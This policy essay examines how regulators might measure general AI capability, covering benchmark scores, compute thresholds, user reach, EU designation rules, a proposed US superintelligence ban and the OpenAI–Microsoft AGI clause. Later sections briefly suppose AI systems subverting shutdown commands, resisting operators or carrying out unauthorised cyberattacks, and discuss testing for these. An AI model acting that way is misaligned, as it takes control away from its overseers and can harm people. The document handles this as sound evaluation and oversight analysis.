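The fifth step requires choosing how much a weak ability should lower the overall score. A model that scores 6, 6, 6 and 2 has an ordinary average of 5, but its harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight, is 4. Among the 15 models that Burden and colleagues examined, the choice rarely changed a score by more than 0.1, because most models were about equally good at all four abilities.

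The threshold mattered much more. By the ordinary average, eight of the 15 models reach 3.5, four reach 4.0 and one reaches 4.5. Burden and colleagues suggest that 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and give GPT-4o as an example of a model it would include. But their table puts GPT-4o at 3.90, just below the threshold. Meta's largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, would also miss it, at 3.73. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, would pass with 4.13.

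Few people would call that small model more general than GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT for over a year. The small model probably does well because the four abilities lean towards reasoning. Burden and colleagues accept that other selections would be defensible, and they leave the threshold to the authorities. Their approach therefore replaces the choice of weights for an unlimited range of tasks with a choice of abilities, which is smaller and easier to argue about but still has no single right answer.

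The framework's best feature is that regulators can check it. If the ratings capture real abilities, they should predict results on questions the model has never seen. ADeLe's predictions routinely score 0.85 or higher on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that, given one question the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong, the method predicts a higher chance of success on the first at least 85% of the time. This is good evidence about benchmark questions but weaker evidence about finished work.

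### A score that follows the leaders

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, take up the question of which models are among the most advanced. They propose six benchmarks and work through an example with four of them and 33 models. After rescaling the scores, they extract the first principal component, as Zhu later did. It accounts for 69% of the variation, and they interpret it as general capability. The resulting formula is

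score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25,

where each benchmark score runs from 0 to 1. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge of many subjects, MATH here means the hardest problems in a mathematics collection, and HumanEval consists of short programming exercises.

The regulator then picks a reference model it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o, whose scores of 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% give a total of 0.99. The French model Mistral Large totals 0.94, which is below the threshold. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA, or three to four more correct answers on the 198-question test, would have put it over.

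To save money, developers would run the benchmarks in stages. A model below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The next stage would set minimums of 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH, and only models that pass it would take the more expensive tests of programming and machine learning.

The ranking is fairly robust. When Hobbhahn and colleagues dropped any one of the four benchmarks, about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order. But most of those pairs are far apart, whereas legal disputes would concern models like Mistral Large.

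In the same example, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models at the time, came third from last because it kept reaching its text limit before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this fault and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. In a working system, the fault would have exempted R1 at the first stage, where it scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro.

A developer would also have a motive to leave such a fault alone. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but here a low score would spare them costly obligations. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a fixed test procedure, a ban on training models on the test questions, and a rule that the regulator's score prevails if it is higher than the company's under the same method. They also expect companies to avoid low scores for fear of looking incompetent, which is plausible for a famous chatbot but less so for a model sold privately.

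The Act's definition creates a harder problem. Because it defines the most advanced capabilities relative to the leading models, the threshold has to rise as those models improve, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating it every six months. Some models would then drop out of the category. But a model that could help someone make a virus in January can still do so in July, even if three better models have come out since. Tests for specific hazards avoid this problem because they compare a model with what a dangerous task requires.

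The benchmarks would need replacing too. A perfect result on all four would score 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 3.11 in early 2025. GPQA is now saturated, so a regulator using the original four would struggle to distinguish between today's best models.

Neither proposal appears to have become official practice. The Joint Research Centre (2025) said it expected the reports to inform policy, but stressed that they express the experts' opinions and not the Commission's position. The Commission's own guidelines of July 2025 use a simpler rule of thumb, which treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.

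### Choosing which models to test

A regulator could use a general measure to decide which models need costly hazard tests, identify models that may pose a hazard not on any list, compare developers and countries, and apply laws or contracts whose terms refer to general ability.

Screening can save a lot of money. If developers release 200 models a year and a full set of hazard tests costs $1 million per model, testing them all would cost $200 million. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run. Six benchmarks within that limit would cost at most about $6,000 per model, or $1.2 million for all 200. If 20 models go on to full testing, the total is $21.2 million, a saving of about $179 million. If a dangerous model that full tests would have caught causes $2 billion of damage on average, the saving is worthwhile as long as there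 is less than about a 9% chance that the 180 models that skipped full testing include one.

Bounded tests could serve as the screen instead of general ones. A short virology quiz and a few dozen simple hacking puzzles would cost about as much to run as GPQA and MATH, and they are more closely related to the harms in question. They would also catch a specialised biology model that is poor at mathematics. For hazards already on the list, several bounded screens are therefore probably better than one general score. But they don't test for unlisted hazards, where an unusually large general improvement may be the only warning sign.

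Developers or countries can also often be compared one domain at a time. A government negotiating over cyber weapons would compare results on cyber tests. But a government that wants to know whether its export controls have slowed a rival's laboratories overall has to combine the domains. The EU's definition also needs an overall comparison, since identifying "the most advanced" models requires ranking them.

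### Training compute

The most popular substitute for a capability score is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and regulators can quantify it. For a language model, a common estimate is

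operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's line. The developer knows this figure before anyone can test the finished model, and cannot lower it by making the model answer badly.

However, compute measures what goes into a model, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later and would escape the presumption. The Act partly allows for this by counting operations spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data, but the models that fall below a fixed threshold still become more capable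 each year.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that compute thresholds can miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing and catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot. The climate example has little force against the EU Act, whose presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The misinformation example is a stronger objection, but a threshold meant to pick out candidates for biological and cyber tests doesn't need to catch every kind of harm.

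Compute thresholds also depend on the general measure they are supposed to replace. Regulators use compute because it correlates with capability, so someone has to keep checking how strong that correlation is and where the threshold should be. In Burden and colleagues' data, the small model that imitates R1 beat a Llama model with 29 times as many parameters. Without a way to compare the two models' abilities, a regulator could not learn from such results and would have no sound basis for updating the threshold. Compute is still a good first filter, because it is easy to measure and hard to fake.

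### Users and designation

Another option is to count users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a report for the Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, that defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. Developers would report monthly figures, which most already collect. The argument is that a biased or misleading model that millions of people talk to daily can do a lot of cumulative harm, even if it is far from the frontier.

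Reach is easy to count and suits this kind of harm well. It is a poor guide to severe misuse, because one user may be enough to cause it. A newly released model has no users, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do. Röttger and Hovy's approach would also bring more companies under regulation and require regulators to become experts on bias and misinformation. CADE reports both as acknowledged drawbacks.

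As a more flexible fallback, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, and types of input and output. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

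This power is valuable because it lets officials respond to evidence that no formula covers. If a model of modest size turned out to be excellent at finding software flaws, the Commission would not have to wait for a new threshold. But the criteria in Annex XIII still include measures of generality, such as the number of tasks a model can do without further training and how easily it learns new ones. Officials would have to count tasks, and the count would depend on how they divide up work, since writing emails could be one task or 50.

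### Two triggers

Vanschoren, one of Hobbhahn's co-authors, argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025) that high capability is not the same as high risk, since a model below the frontier might still help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The paper proposes a dual trigger, under which regulators would classify models by combining their general capabilities with the harmful tendencies they show on safety benchmarks.

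The tests would come in two tiers. All general-purpose models would take a cheap set of capability benchmarks, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of human control. Models that score below a minimum and show no warning signs would normally need no further testing. The rest, and any models meant for sensitive settings like medical diagnosis, would take more demanding tests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

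The tiers undermine part of Vanschoren's case for the second trigger. The first tier has no quick check for biological or cyber risks, so a model that was mediocre overall but very good at virology could pass through without anyone testing its virology. Vanschoren's exception covers models designed for sensitive uses, but a developer who didn't know about the skill wouldn't report such a use. Adding a short hazard quiz to the first tier would largely solve the problem with little extra effort.

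The second trigger also needs better tests than regulators have now. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, many of them narrow, and calls the tests for manipulation and loss of control early-stage. One of Vanschoren's examples for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which indicates how much a model might do without supervision but not whether it would resist its operators. It is also close to a general capability measure.

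### A ban on superintelligence

A US bill would impose criminal penalties based partly on an AI system's general ability. Sanders and Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. One part of the definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Another covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill has not become law.

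The definition does not specify which humans count or how many domains make a broad range. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating their scale so that one person in 10^L can do a task at level L. Nobody has done this for the whole scale, and checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 volunteers. If the calibration held, GPT-4o's average of 3.9 would mean it could do tasks that roughly one person in 8,000 can do. On that reading, a chatbot from 2024 was already superhuman in four broad abilities. In Epoch AI's tests of real work, no model met the standard for employees in November 2026, which supports the opposite reading. A ban based on this definition could therefore cover ChatGPT as it was two years ago or no system that exists today.

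A court could eventually settle what the definition means, but a developer who could face prison needs to know in advance. Legislators could write a test into the law, such as matching the median professional in 30 of O*NET's occupations. Anyone could dispute the choice of occupations, and a developer could stay legal by making a model slightly worse at a few of them. Still, a definition with known flaws would be easier to obey than one with no method of measurement.

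The bill also targets "precursor" traits, which are supposed to identify dangerous systems before they reach superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a problem if the traits are meant as an early warning, because traits that current systems already have cannot show that the danger is getting closer. The objection matters less to someone who thinks current systems are dangerous enough to stop, and the bill would pause advanced AI development anyway.

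Traits at least allow bounded tests. The sponsors' summary doesn't list the precursors, but it names two dangerous capabilities, subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, that a new federal agency would have to see removed. An evaluator can test for each, but the law would have to set a maximum acceptable rate. To be 95% confident that a model subverts shutdown in fewer than one run in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a case, and those runs would cover only the situations the evaluator thought of.

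According to Reason, Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. If the ban applied once AI had sped up research by a set amount, regulators would need the measurements that METR found so uncertain at Anthropic. If it prohibited a practice, such as letting AI systems design and train their successors without human approval, inspectors could check company records instead. This version is easier to enforce, although companies and regulators would argue about what counts as approval.

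### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

For years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on a judgement of general ability. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for access to its technology, but the original deal excluded AGI and left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had achieved it. The board could therefore end Microsoft's access by a judgement that no test could confirm. In 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is much easier to check than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competition and customers as well as on what the systems can do.

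The companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, so the end of those payments no longer depended on general ability.

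This is fairly strong evidence against writing general capability into contracts, because both companies had excellent lawyers, access to the models and a lot of money at stake. It is weaker evidence about public safety. A fixed date is a good way to divide revenue, since the parties can price in the risk that the date is wrong, but a law that banned dangerous systems from 2030 would do nothing about one that appeared in 2028.

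### Regulating uses

Regulators could also stop classifying models and regulate what people do with them. Wang and colleagues give the main argument for this. They contrast general-purpose models with systems built for a single task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Someone evaluating the loan system knows what the system is supposed to do, can define the range of applicants it will see, and can compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Other evaluators can repeat the test and get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single intended task, so an evaluator doesn't know what to test it against or which situations to include.

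They conclude that regulators should mostly target applications and their consequences. A legal regulator could then require the law firm to test its contract-review tool on its own contracts before using it for clients. A medical regulator could set different conditions for a diagnostic tool that runs on the same model. Neither regulator would need to know the model's ECI. Wang and colleagues warn that rules about technology invite evasion, and give the example of the EU's controls on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which also alter a plant's genes and may be no safer.

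The lack of a single intended task is a convincing reason not to certify a model as safe in general, but a weaker reason not to test it for particular dangers. Wang and colleagues criticise California's S.B. 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for requiring developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before anyone knew how people would use it. But evaluators can choose a task themselves, even one the developer never intended. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models could break into a hardened network, and the result was informative even though neither OpenAI nor its customers had built the models for that purpose.

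Use-based rules work poorly against people who ignore them, such as someone planning a biological attack. Wang and colleagues accept this and allow rules based on a model's technical properties when three conditions hold: rules on uses are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the costs. They discuss engineered pandemics as a possible case. A compute threshold that triggers biological tests could meet these conditions, but the same threshold would be hard to justify as a response to biased hiring software.

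They also recommend protecting the other steps that an attacker has to complete. Someone who wants to release a virus needs materials, equipment and a laboratory as well as advice, so governments can require suppliers to screen orders for genetic material and can license work with dangerous organisms. These controls work whichever model the attacker uses, so nobody has to rank the models first. But a government deciding how strict to make them needs to know which barriers AI is lowering. Screening orders remains effective if models mainly help with planning, but not if they can design a weapon from materials that no supplier screens. The government would find out about that ability in time only by testing for it specifically.
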